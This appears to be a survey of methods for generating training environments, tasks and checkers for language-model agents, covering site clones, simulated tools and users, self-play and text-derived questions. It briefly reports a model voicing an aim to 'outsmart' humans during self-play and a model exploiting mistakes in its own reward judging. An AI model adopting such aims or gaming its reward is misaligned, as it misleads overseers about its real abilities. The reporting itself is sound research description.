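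Having a separate agent inspect the work seems useful. Xie and colleagues matched 229 reports by the building agent with reports by the inspecting agent. The builder had passed its own work in 219 of them, and the inspector found well-supported defects in 39. But the researchers could confirm that both agents had examined the same version in only one of those cases, so the other 38 don't prove that the builder overlooked something.

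A copy that looks more like the original site doesn't always work better. Xie and colleagues compared WebAnything's copies of five sites with those from WebHarbor, which people build with the help of coding agents. Annotators who didn't know which system had made each copy judged WebAnything's to look more like the original for 12 of 14 page states and called the other two ties. But WebAnything's copies passed 19 of 30 functional tests, while WebHarbor's passed 23. In a separate comparison on five other clones, WebAnything passed 29 of 33 tests and VeriEnv passed 21. VeriEnv's result is well below the 90% functionality that its own human reviewers reported, though the tests came from a rival team and covered few sites.

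### What training on the copies achieved

Xie and colleagues have made 244 sites and 12,984 tasks that an agent has completed and a checker has accepted. They and Chae and colleagues trained their models to imitate successful rollouts, while InfiniteWeb used reinforcement learning on 600 tasks. The scores are percentages:

| Training sites | Model | Test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEnv | Qwen3-4B | WebArena-Lite (self-hosted sites) | 7.9 → 13.9 |
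| | | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | 13.2 → 20.5 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | WebArena-Lite | 3.0 → 12.7 |
| | | Online-Mind2Web | 11.4 → 24.6 |
| InfiniteWeb | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Online-Mind2Web | 23.0 → 28.7 |
| | | OSWorld (desktop programs) | 24.5 → 31.4 |
| WebAnything | Qwen3.5-9B | REAL (simulated sites) | 24.2 → 34.1 |
| | | WebArena-Verified (self-hosted sites) | 16.4 → 29.7 |

The improvements on live sites matter most, because they suggest that skills learned on imperfect copies carry over. They are also harder to verify. Chae and colleagues had to use a judge to score the live tasks, for the same reason that live sites are hard to train on. Llama got almost the same score on live sites (24.1%) after training on existing collections of web tasks, though Chae and colleagues attribute this to overlap between those collections and the benchmark.

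InfiniteWeb's gain on desktop programs is more surprising, since its training sites contain no desktop software. Much of the gain came from tasks in the Chrome browser, where the score rose from 22.9% to 36.9%, while the scores for spreadsheets and presentations barely changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the trained model was also less likely to stop early. When asked to switch a code editor to Arabic, the original model scrolled through part of the language list and stopped after five steps, but the trained model continued until it found the option.

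WebAnything's overall score on WebArena-Verified rose, but its score on information-seeking tasks fell from 20.8% to 12.0%. Formatting errors caused much of the low score. When Xie and colleagues ignored errors in answer format, the trained model passed 105 of the 325 tasks instead of 39. They rescored only the trained model, so the result doesn't show whether training made it better or worse at finding the information.

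## Should the tools and users be code or a language model?

Most of the environments described so far use code to respond to the policy. When the policy refunds order 17, a program adds a row to the refunds table and returns a confirmation. A language model can replace both the program and the database. It reads the policy's call, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far, and writes what the tool would probably have returned, such as "Refund of $40 issued".

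Such a simulator can contradict itself. Suppose the policy looks up order 17, and the simulator replies that no such order exists. The policy issues a refund for it anyway, and the simulator confirms the refund, because a confirmation usually follows a well-formed refund request. In a coded shop, both tools read the same table, so their results can't conflict about whether the order exists.

This leaves the checker with nothing definite to examine. The query needs a refunds table, and if the simulator writes one at the end, the table will conflict with one of its earlier replies whether or not it lists the refund. The gate is also less useful, because the reference solution may succeed in one run and fail in the next. Contradictions also distort GRPO's comparison within a group. Eight rollouts of the same task can take place in eight slightly different shops, so two rollouts in which the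 policy acts equally well may get advantages of opposite sign.

Simulation still has advantages. Nobody has to write or repair the application, and the simulator can imitate any tool that somebody can describe. It can also respond to the unusual inputs that Agent World Model's generated code often failed to handle. But a simulator takes more compute to run than a coded environment, which needs almost none to reply once it exists. Agent World Model trains on 1,024 rollouts at a time, each with up to 20 turns, so a simulator might have to write about 20,000 replies per training step.

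### The same tasks with and without code

Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on Agent World Model's tasks and tools. In one version, the generated code responded to the policy's calls, and in the other, GPT-5 simulated the responses. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% on BFCLv3 after training with code and 52.5% after training with the simulator, slightly below its score before training. On τ²-bench, it scored 33.5% with code and 31.3% with the simulator. Training with code gave higher scores in all nine overall comparisons, and in four of them, the model trained with the simulator scored lower than it had before training.

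The simulator did better in 8 of the 36 category comparisons across the three models. Its largest clear win was on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, where the 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.2% after simulated training and 23.5% after training with code. The two smaller models also did better on BFCLv3's hallucination tests after simulated training (75.5% against 73.7%, and 74.1% against 70.8%). Wang and colleagues suspect that their own reward caused the weaker results, because it encouraged tool calls and penalized refusals. With simulated training, the largest model scored half a point higher on requests with several turns and on telecom tasks. The remaining three wins, on web search and browser tasks, were by one or two tasks each.

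The comparison probably changes more than the tools' replies. A simulated shop has no database for the checking function to read, so a judge presumably had to score those rollouts from the text alone. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the coded environments but gave the judge only the rollout. The table puts those results between the other two (all scores are percentages):

| Model size | Benchmark | Simulator | Code, judge sees only the rollout | Code, judge also sees database changes |
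|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | BFCLv3 | 55.5 | 51.9 | 64.5 |
| | τ²-bench | 13.7 | 15.6 | 22.6 |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 8 billion | BFCLv3 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 65.9 |
| | τ²-bench | 31.3 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| | MCP-Universe | 6.1 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| 14 billion | BFCLv3 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| | τ²-bench | 31.4 | 31.0 | 39.0 |
| | MCP-Universe | 10.6 | 10.6 | 12.3 |

Without the database evidence, code beats the simulator four times, loses four times and ties once. So the main benefit of code in this experiment seems to be that it leaves behind a state the reward can depend on. More consistent replies during the rollout apparently mattered less.

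### The best results for simulation

Two projects report that training in a simulated environment can match or beat training in the real one. The simpler one is Simia, from *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025). Its simulator is o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with no special training. The prompt contains the tool descriptions, the reply format, the conversation and one recorded rollout as an example. In one case, the policy asked for a customer's details, and o4-mini made up whatever the conversation didn't contain, such as a plausible address. At the end, o4-mini also decides whether the policy succeeded and sets the reward to 1 or 0.

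Li, Inan and colleagues tested this on OfficeBench, whose tasks involve programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters first learned by imitation, then practised on tasks that used one program, and was tested on tasks that used two or three. Reinforcement learning in the real environment raised its scores from 57.8% to 60.8% with two programs and from 27.3% to 28.6% with three. Reinforcement learning in the simulator raised them to 64.7% and 34.5%.

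Judging by the percentages, the test sets had about 51 and 55 tasks, so the simulator led by about two tasks on one and three on the other. Li, Inan and colleagues suggest that the simulator's error messages helped. The real environment returned a short, fixed message when an action failed, while o4-mini's messages gave the reason, for instance that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. If that is right, the real environment might have done as well with better error messages.

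On the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, reinforcement learning with the simulator added only 1.7 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.7 for another model. Imitation had already raised Qwen3-8B from 23.8% to 49.3%. In that earlier stage, it learned from about 90,000 rollouts that GPT-5 and o4-mini had written from start to finish, based on some 5,000 existing rollouts that closely resembled the benchmark's own tasks.

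*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamGym, a system developed mostly at Meta that trains its simulator. A language model adds to each recorded step from a real environment an explanation of why the action had its result. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then learns to write the explanation, followed by the result. While the policy trains, the simulator also looks up similar past steps to guide its answer. The simulator describes a web page as a short list of elements, without the underlying code, and gives a reward of 1 at the end if it judges the task complete. It also writes variations on tasks that the policy solves only some of the time.

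Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained three models with two reinforcement learning algorithms on WebShop, a shopping benchmark, and ALFWorld, which has household tasks. The policies trained entirely in simulation scored lower than those trained on 80,000 real steps in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and by an average of 3.7 points over all 12, although the researchers describe the results as on par. After another 5,000 steps in the real environment, the simulation-trained policies were ahead in 9 of the 12, again by an average of 3.7 points. That is a good result for a sixteenth of the real interaction, but the simulator had also learned from real recordings.

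The new tasks account for part of this result. Without them, the WebShop score fell from 63.9% to 57.3%, compared with 65.0% for training in the real environment. Extra tasks might also have improved training in the real environment, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of simulation.

DreamGym's strongest case is WebArena-Lite, which is slow to run and hard to reset. DreamGym reports success rates above 30% in its text, but its results table shows 9.1% to 14.5% after simulated training and 4.8% to 7.3% after training on the real sites. With GRPO, the gains are 5 to 11 tasks out of about 165. Llama-3.2-3B scored 13.3% with GRPO, close to the 12.7% it reached after imitating rollouts on VeriEnv's recreated websites.

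### Simulated users

A customer is much harder to program than a refund tool, because a script would have to recognize every way the policy might ask for something like an order number. τ²-bench therefore combines coded tools with a language model that plays the customer. This simulated user receives private instructions describing what the customer wants and knows, and the policy has to find this out by asking. In the telecom tasks, the user also has tools, for example to turn off airplane mode on a simulated phone. The reward depends mainly on the final state of the database.

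Simulated users often break their instructions. For *τ²-Bench* (2025), two reviewers read each conversation in a sample and found user errors in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. Errors that made the task impossible occurred in 13%, 12% and 6%, although a caption in the same paper reports none for telecom. In *AURA* (2025), GPT-4o played the user on an earlier version of the benchmark and departed from its instructions in 11 of 50 airline conversations.

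*AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports a much lower rate, with 4 incorrect replies out of 312 (1.3%), but it counts replies, whereas the others count conversations. If errors were independent, about 12% of conversations with ten user replies would contain at least one incorrect reply.

The effect on the reward depends on the error. Suppose the simulated customer in the shop says "order 18" when the instructions say 17. The policy cancels and refunds order 18, but the query returns 0, so training penalizes the policy for following the request. At the airline rate of 13%, about two in three groups of eight rollouts would contain at least one conversation that the simulated user made impossible to complete.

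Other errors leave the reward unchanged but make the task easier. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) had GPT-5.5 attempt 375 tasks with each of seven language models as the user. Changing only the user moved the average reward from 64.4% to 79.6%. A judge found the user had broken its instructions in 24.4% of the successful conversations. Most often, it gave away information too early, for example by opening with the customer's name and phone number. Giving information early lowered the success rate by only about 4 points on average, while abandoning or changing the customer's goal lowered it by about 52.

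When users revealed too much, successful rollouts contained about one fewer tool call on average. A policy trained on such conversations could earn full rewards while getting less practice at gathering information. Jain and Sandhu did not train a policy, so the size of this effect is unknown.

The policy's style also affects how reliably a simulated user follows its instructions. Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, gave simulated users long instructions such as "try these five car models in order, then book a restaurant". A large Qwen model playing the user followed the instructions in 62.8% of cases when the assistant reported only which task had succeeded or failed, and in 92.8% when the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, apparently because the replies reminded the user what it had already tried. In reinforcement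 learning, a policy could therefore earn more reward by repeating details that a human customer wouldn't need.

Even a simulated user that follows its instructions may not behave like a person. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents left out required information or gave wrong information in 31.4% of tasks with simulated users, but in 12.2% to 23.6% with different groups of people. People also make mistakes that cause failures. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) attributes 21% of failures with human users to the user, compared with 29% with GPT-5.4 Mini as the user and 35% with a small Llama model. Overall success rates were 61% with people, 70% with GPT-5.4 Mini and 40% with Llama.

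Making simulated users less helpful isn't an easy way to prepare a policy for real ones. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained policies on simulated users' replies with parts removed. These policies did no better with users who gave incomplete replies than policies trained on full replies. The removed details determined the reward, so the policy often had no way to earn it.

### Combining code and simulation

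For a shop, a bank or a booking site, the evidence favours coded tools, because the code takes little effort to generate and a checker can examine the result. A language-model simulator makes more sense if the real system is hard to copy or reset and recordings of its behaviour exist. DreamGym's results suggest using the simulator for most of the training and finishing with a short period in the real environment.

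An environment can also combine code and simulation. In the shop, a program could maintain the orders and refunds while a language model wrote the product reviews, which no checker needs to read. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) simulates only error messages. It trains a model to explain why a tool call failed without giving away the correct call, so the policy can practise recovering from mistakes. Such messages could provide the informative feedback that may have helped Simia, while code could still handle the successful calls. Li, Jin and colleagues list hybrids of code and neural simulation as a direction for future research.

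For users, the practical choice is usually a language model with supervision. Teja and colleagues had the simulated user record what it had tried and what happened, then reason about the next step before each reply. This raised the large Qwen model's average over five styles of assistant from 80.0% to 93.5% and nearly removed the differences between the styles, but it made a smaller model with 32 billion parameters worse. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead trains a model to play the user, then keeps it fixed while the policy learns.

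Developers can also discard faulty conversations before they affect the reward. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), a benchmark for agents that search medical records, detects such conversations and reruns them. The most common reason, in 41.8% of cases, is that the user left out a necessary detail. But a judge won't find every fault. In Jain and Sandhu's telecom tasks, a program compared the user's tool calls with the required ones and found 54 conversations in which the user had skipped an action. The judge had passed the user on every criterion in 23 of them.

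## Can a model set its own tasks and write its own checkers?

As a policy improves, it learns less from a fixed set of tasks because it solves more of them on every attempt. Many pipelines also depend on a model stronger than the policy to write the tasks, and the developer of the strongest model doesn't have one. Self-play addresses both problems by having a proposer keep writing new tasks while a solver learns to solve them. Often the same model plays both roles. Self-play is familiar from AlphaZero, which became superhuman at Go by playing against itself.

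A model that proposes its own tasks has no equivalent of the rules of Go, which determine who wins, and it may write tasks that are impossible, trivial or broken. Self-play on generated tasks therefore needs a reliable source of right answers and a way to steer the model towards useful tasks.

### Python puzzles with computed answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model write and solve puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to supply the missing part. Take a program for the run-of-numbers exercise, which returns the largest total, 7, for the list 2, −5, 4, 3. This program can lead to three kinds of puzzle:

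- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the list, and predicts the output.
- Abduction: the solver sees the program and the output 7, and must find an input that produces it. The checker runs the program on the solver's input, so a list that contains only the number 7 is as good as the original.
- Induction: the solver sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and must write the program. The checker also tries inputs that the solver hasn't seen, so a program that merely stores the visible answers fails.

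The proposer writes programs, inputs and descriptions, and the Python interpreter computes the outputs, so they can't be wrong in the way that a majority vote can. Even a faulty program makes a sound deduction puzzle, because the solver has to predict what the program returns, not what it should return. For example, if a program that looks for the best total starts with a best total of zero, it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, and 0 is the right prediction.

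The interpreter also removes broken puzzles. It discards programs that crash, return nothing or use certain packages that could damage the system. It runs each program twice to exclude those with random output, though a program that returns one of two values at random still passes half the time. But nothing checks that the description in an induction puzzle matches the program. If the description asks for the largest total and the original program has the zero bug, a solver that writes a correct program will fail on a hidden list of negative numbers.

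### What the proposer earns

To discourage puzzles that are too easy or too hard, the solver attempts each one several times. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of attempts that succeed:

- If *s* is 0 or 1, the reward is 0.
- Otherwise, the reward is 1 − *s*.

If 2 of 8 attempts succeed, the proposer earns 0.75. It gets a negative reward if its proposal doesn't produce a valid puzzle. An abduction puzzle based on a program that encrypts its input would be practically impossible to solve, so the proposer would earn nothing for it.

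Zhao and colleagues describe this reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the highest reward for eight attempts is 0.875, for a puzzle that the solver gets right only once. How difficult the best puzzles are depends on the number of attempts. If the solver succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The second term accounts for cases where every attempt fails. With 8 attempts, the average reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time, and with 64 attempts, about 6% of the time. A solver trained with GRPO learns most from tasks it solves half the time, so this reward favours somewhat harder puzzles than would be ideal.

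The proposer could still earn a high reward by repeating one good puzzle. To encourage variety, its prompt includes several past puzzles and an instruction to write a different one. The process starts from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

### What the puzzles taught

Zhao and colleagues trained six models and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows five of the models, and the overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages:

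| Starting model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The paper's main claim is that the 7-billion-parameter Coder model, trained by self-play, beat the best model trained on human-curated questions by 1.8 points (50.4 against 48.6). But the latter model started from plain Qwen2.5-7B. Self-play from that same starting point reached 46.8, which is 1.8 points lower than training on human-curated questions and almost the same as Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version (46.7). When both methods start from the Coder model, self-play scores higher than reinforcement learning on ACECODER's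 tests (50.4 against 44.3).

Puzzles about code improved mathematics surprisingly much, since the other models trained on coding tasks gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Some of the improvement probably came from learning to present answers properly. The 14-billion-parameter Coder model started below the plain 7-billion-parameter model in mathematics, which suggests that its initial score understated its ability. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen models can also improve at mathematics when the rewards are random. The Llama model gained 3.2 points overall, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-curated questions.

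Most of the improvement didn't depend on training the proposer. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, plain Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.4, keeping 5.6 of the 7.0 points it gained when both were trained. Variety in the puzzles mattered more, as the score fell to 43.8 without past puzzles in the prompt and to 43.3 with deduction puzzles alone.

The Llama model also produced some worrying reasoning during training, including a stated aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues conclude that self-play still needs human oversight, even if nobody has to write the tasks.

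*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) replaces the interpreter with existing optimization software and applies the approach to optimization problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery plan. The trained model correctly answered 90.3% of the questions in six benchmarks, more than most models trained on expert-written examples.

### Tasks that come with wrong answers

The proposer needs information about what the environment contains to write a task for a tool-using agent. A request to return an order is useless if the order doesn't exist. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (Zhou, Levine and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the proposer use the tools first, for example to look up a shop's customers and orders. The proposer then writes an instruction, a checking function, a reference solution and three failure cases (plausible but wrong results).

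A program keeps the task only if the checking function accepts the solution and rejects all three failure cases. Otherwise, the proposer receives the error and can revise the task. A good failure case for order 17 would also cancel order 18, exposing the fault in the shop's query. The failure cases resemble *UI-Mate*'s hard negatives, except that one model writes everything.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which played both roles, rarely wrote a complete task. When Zhou and colleagues required only a checking function that ran, 47.7% of the model's proposals for a simulated shop passed. Also requiring a reference solution reduced this to 9.5%, and adding the failure cases reduced it to 5.2%.

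One of the researchers then inspected 50 rollouts for each version of the filter. Requiring a solution removed many impossible tasks but increased the share of false positives. A function that accepts everything, even an untouched database, always accepts the solution, so such functions became more common among the remaining tasks. Once the filter included the failure cases, the sample had no false positives, although a rate of a few percent could go unnoticed in 50 rollouts.

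Many false negatives remained, usually because the instruction left out a detail. In one task, the agent had to return "one of my latest orders", but the function accepted only a particular order. The filter can miss this kind of error because the function, solution and failure cases can all use the same order, and the filter doesn't test whether the instruction identifies it.

The proposer in this system stays fixed, and only the solver learns. Llama trained on 800 tasks for each of four existing environments by imitating its own successful rollouts, and its average success rate rose from 12.0% to 23.5%. Success at web browsing rose from 16.2% to 44.9%, which accounted for more than half of the average gain, while success in the shop rose only from 8.9% to 13.0%. An earlier method, in which the same model wrote instructions without exploring and then judged the results, reached an average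 of 12.9%.

The skills were also quite specific. A single model trained on all four environments scored 23.0%, slightly below the average for four separate models. Zhou and colleagues found that the models had mainly learned the peculiarities of each environment, such as asking for a customer's email address and zip code before looking up an account. They also compared the model's own calculation tasks with 800 others generated from hand-written examples and checked by the researchers. The checked tasks led to better results, so the proposer's mistakes apparently still hurt performance.

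### Planting bugs

Software provides a different safeguard, because the proposer can start with code that works. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an agent plants a bug in a repository, writes tests that expose it, and then learns to repair it. Undoing the change always repairs the bug, so the task can't be impossible. Running the tests with and without the bug shows whether they detect it. Trivial bugs, such as a missing bracket, are harder to rule out, as are tests that demand some arbitrary detail of the original code.

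Like SWE-smith, this method injects bugs into working code, but the model being trained plants them, so the bugs can become more complex as the model improves. The method needs only the source code and its installed dependencies, so it could use repositories without tests or issues. Installing those repositories remains an obstacle, as it was for *SWE-rebench V2*.

The trained agent improved steadily on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and stayed ahead of agents trained on human data. Both benchmarks contain issues written by people, which the agent had not needed for training, so the result is better evidence than a high score on its own bugs would be. The paper calls its results early.

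### Raising the difficulty in steps

Prime Intellect's *General Agent* (May 2026) describes task creation as a game between a task writer and a solver. The writer, the open model GLM-5.1, invents a small application with a database and tools, then writes an instruction, a checking function and a reference solution. The task must then pass the gate. In the simplest task for a day spa, for example, a customer named Sarah wants a Swedish massage with any available therapist.

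The writer then makes the task harder in four steps, for instance by adding a budget, irrelevant tools or spelling mistakes. GPT-5-mini attempts the task 20 times at each level. Its success rate must be at least 80% on the first version, 60 to 80% on the next, and so on down to 0 to 20% on the last. If the rate falls outside the range for that level, the writer revises the task.

These bands keep the tasks from all being trivial, and the reference solution shows that the tools can produce an accepted result. But the last band extends to zero, so it could admit a task that is impossible because its instruction omits a detail. Like the shop's query, Sarah's checking function misses side effects, so it would accept a policy that also booked her three other treatments.

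The process produced 4,504 tasks in 1,040 domains. They are probably too easy for the strongest models, since GLM-5.1 solves 79% even at the hardest level. Prime Intellect plans to continue from those tasks with a stronger solver.

The evidence from training is limited so far. In a reinforcement learning run with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average reward rose from 30% to about 70%, but Prime Intellect gives no benchmark scores for it. An NVIDIA base model improved from 18.9% to 52.3% on BFCLv3 after imitating 4,417 GLM-5.1 rollouts. Prime Intellect didn't filter those rollouts by success, so the improvement is little evidence of how well the checkers work. The task writer was not trained, although the company wants to train both players in future.

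### When the majority decides what is right

Many questions have no program that can compute the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) starts with two copies of a base model. One learns to propose questions near the limit of what the other can solve. The other learns to solve them, with its most common answer to each question taken as correct. Huang and colleagues report that this raised Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base gained 3.81 points on general reasoning after three rounds.

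Rewarding difficult questions is riskier in *R-Zero* than in *Absolute Zero*, where running the Python code gives the right answer even when the solver's answers disagree. *R-Zero* treats the solver's most common answer as correct. It also rewards the proposer most for questions near the solver's limit, where the solver's answers are likely to be divided and the most common one is least reliable.

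*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) explains what happens when a policy learns from its own majority answers. Let *p* be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer. If the policy adapted fully to the reward in each round, the new probability would be

*p*′ = *pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by *k*, a number above 1 that depends on how strongly the training method keeps the policy close to its previous behaviour. With *k* = 2, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 57%, 73%, 84% and then 91%. Real training steps are smaller but move in the same direction. The formula is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

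Training can still begin well when most majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. If all eight attempts are wrong and only two agree, those two get an undeserved reward, but the other six correctly get nothing. Once the policy gives that answer every time, all eight get an undeserved reward.

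*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority answers worked as well as or better than training on the true answers. Then the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Better settings delayed the collapse, but even with the most stable ones, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

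An average score can hide the damage at first. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which the success rate stayed level or rose, even though the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%.

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of problems. In 600 training steps, the Qwen model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. It even improved on outside benchmarks after training on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) offers this explanation. Every problem reinforces a change that affects all answers, such as a preference for a particular number, while a change specific to one problem is reinforced only by that problem, so the general change has a greater advantage when there are more problems. In the paper's experiments,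 removing the general change prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

R-Zero's proposer keeps adding questions, so its solver is closer to the large, unstable case. However, the collapse experiments used fixed sets of problems. They give reason to expect collapse in long R-Zero runs, but they don't show how soon it would begin or whether changing the questions would delay it.

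### A little outside verification

Gupta and Joshi conclude that a small amount of outside verification recovers most of the loss. They describe three methods:

- A proof checker called Lean tested the majority answer before it counted as correct. One model then averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training on true answers.
- Buying correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.
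- A checker that used tools gave some votes more weight than others. This beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25 to 39% of the answers that the checker approved were right. Using the same checker to exclude answers made the results worse.

The amount of outside help varies. The Lean method does not check every rollout, but it still needs a proof for each majority answer it accepts. Many questions outside mathematics have no formal proof.

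A model can sometimes check its own work if checking is much easier than solving. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model judged its own answers, and at around step 200 it began to exploit its own judging mistakes. Reward accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate continued to rise. Simple arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because the model only has to check whether an expression equals the target.

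### Does self-play need no data?

The method that Zhao and colleagues call "zero data" uses no human-written questions or answers in training, but its base model had already learned from human text and code, and people designed Python, the three types of puzzle and the rewards. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* also relies on existing shops and websites, and Self-play SWE-RL relies on existing repositories.

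Self-play also lacks a measure of which tasks are useful, because running a program shows only what the program does. A solver might correctly predict the product of two long numbers in 2 of 8 attempts because it makes careless arithmetic mistakes. The proposer earns 0.75 for this puzzle, the same as for an equally often solved puzzle that teaches the solver a new programming technique.

A task can also be difficult for a doubtful reason. At the hardest level of Prime Intellect's spa environment, a pregnant customer named Mia wants a massage with soft pressure. The spa offers a prenatal massage, but the database lists its pressure as medium, so the checker requires a couples massage, which has light pressure. GLM-5.1 succeeds in only 22% of attempts and usually fails by booking the prenatal massage. The task may teach a policy to read the database carefully, but a human receptionist would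 probably question the data before booking a couples massage for one person.

The success rate doesn't show whether a task is hard in a useful way or just an odd way. To find out whether their Python puzzles were useful, Zhao and colleagues had to test the trained models on nine human-made benchmarks.

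## How is ordinary text turned into questions with checkable answers?

A Python interpreter can supply the right answers only to questions about programs. Textbooks, forum posts and web pages contain reasoning about chemistry, medicine and many other subjects, but mostly as explanations, which no program can score. A language model can use the answers already in this text to write questions that are answered with a multiple-choice option, a number or a short phrase. The checker then only has to compare the policy's answer with the one from the text.

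### One passage, step by step

*Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) turns ordinary text into questions by removing part of the text. One example starts from a textbook question about adding ammonia to a copper sulfate solution, which produces a solid and a dark blue liquid. In the textbook's three-step answer, ammonia reacts with water to produce hydroxide, the hydroxide combines with copper to form the solid, and more ammonia dissolves the solid.

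GPT-5 removes the equation for the first step, NH₃ + H₂O ⇌ NH₄⁺ + OH⁻. It then writes at least ten distractors, which are wrong equations of similar length and style. In one, ammonia reacts with hydroxide instead of water. The policy sees the question, the explanation with its gap, and nine options in random order. It earns a reward of 1 for picking the removed equation.

Lu and colleagues applied this to three collections and produced over 700,000 tasks. The first collection has about 600,000 questions and answers from a mathematics competition forum, including many proofs. The second has 650,000 questions from nearly 12,000 university textbooks. The third consists of programming problems from *rStar-Coder* that have a solution but no tests.

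Ordinary web pages need more preparation. GPT-5 first extracts or summarizes a useful passage, or returns nothing if the page has none. Some gaps are easy to fill from the surrounding words, so the pipeline drops any question that the policy answers correctly in all 16 attempts. Lu and colleagues didn't use this filter on the textbook and forum questions, which they considered hard enough.

### When a training set is used up

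The new tasks were meant to help models that had stopped learning from their old ones. Lu and colleagues tested this on ProRL-1.5B-v2, the heavily trained small model that RLVE's designers also used. Only about 25% of the 136,000 tasks in its training set still produced the mixture of successes and failures that GRPO needs, compared with about 70% of the Golden Goose tasks.

The 70% figure may overstate how useful the new tasks are. A policy guessing at random among nine options would get both right and wrong answers in 16 attempts on 85% of questions, so a mix of right and wrong answers doesn't show that the policy has anything to learn from a question. The model had also trained at length on the old tasks but never on the new ones.

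Benchmark scores are better evidence. Another 1,100 GPU hours on the old tasks raised the small model's score by 0.63 points in mathematics, 0.95 in coding and 0.13 in science. With the Golden Goose tasks added, the gains were 2.71, 2.12 and 3.48 points. With a similar amount of compute, training on RLVE's hand-built environments was highly effective in mathematics but added only 0.62 points in science. The small science gain is plausible because a program can generate unlimited mathematics problems, such as integrals, but can't generate facts about medicine.

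A stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, used up the old tasks much sooner, after about 300 training steps. The table shows its scores as percentages:

| Benchmarks | Before training | 333 steps on old tasks | 156 more steps on old tasks | 270 more steps with new tasks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (six) | 68.2 | 71.7 | 70.4 | 73.8 |
| Coding (six) | 42.6 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 55.7 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 60.3 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 66.8 |
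| Logic puzzles | 34.0 | 80.1 | 81.1 | 81.3 |

In the paper's main result, training with the new tasks raised the average score across mathematics, coding and science by 2.27 points, while training without them lowered it by 0.79. The two versions ended with almost the same score on logic puzzles, which the new tasks don't include. The version with the new tasks also trained for longer, but more training on the old tasks alone might not have helped, since two of the scores were already falling.

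Lu and colleagues also converted web pages about computer security, a field for which they knew of no public set of checkable tasks, into about 180,000 questions. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on three security benchmarks rose from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from a test on threat intelligence, where the score rose by 10.4 points, while the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7. The best version of Primus, a Llama model specially trained on security texts, averaged 67.9%, but Qwen was already 6.6 points ahead of it before this training. All three benchmarks are multiple-choice, so practice with the format may account for part of the improvement.

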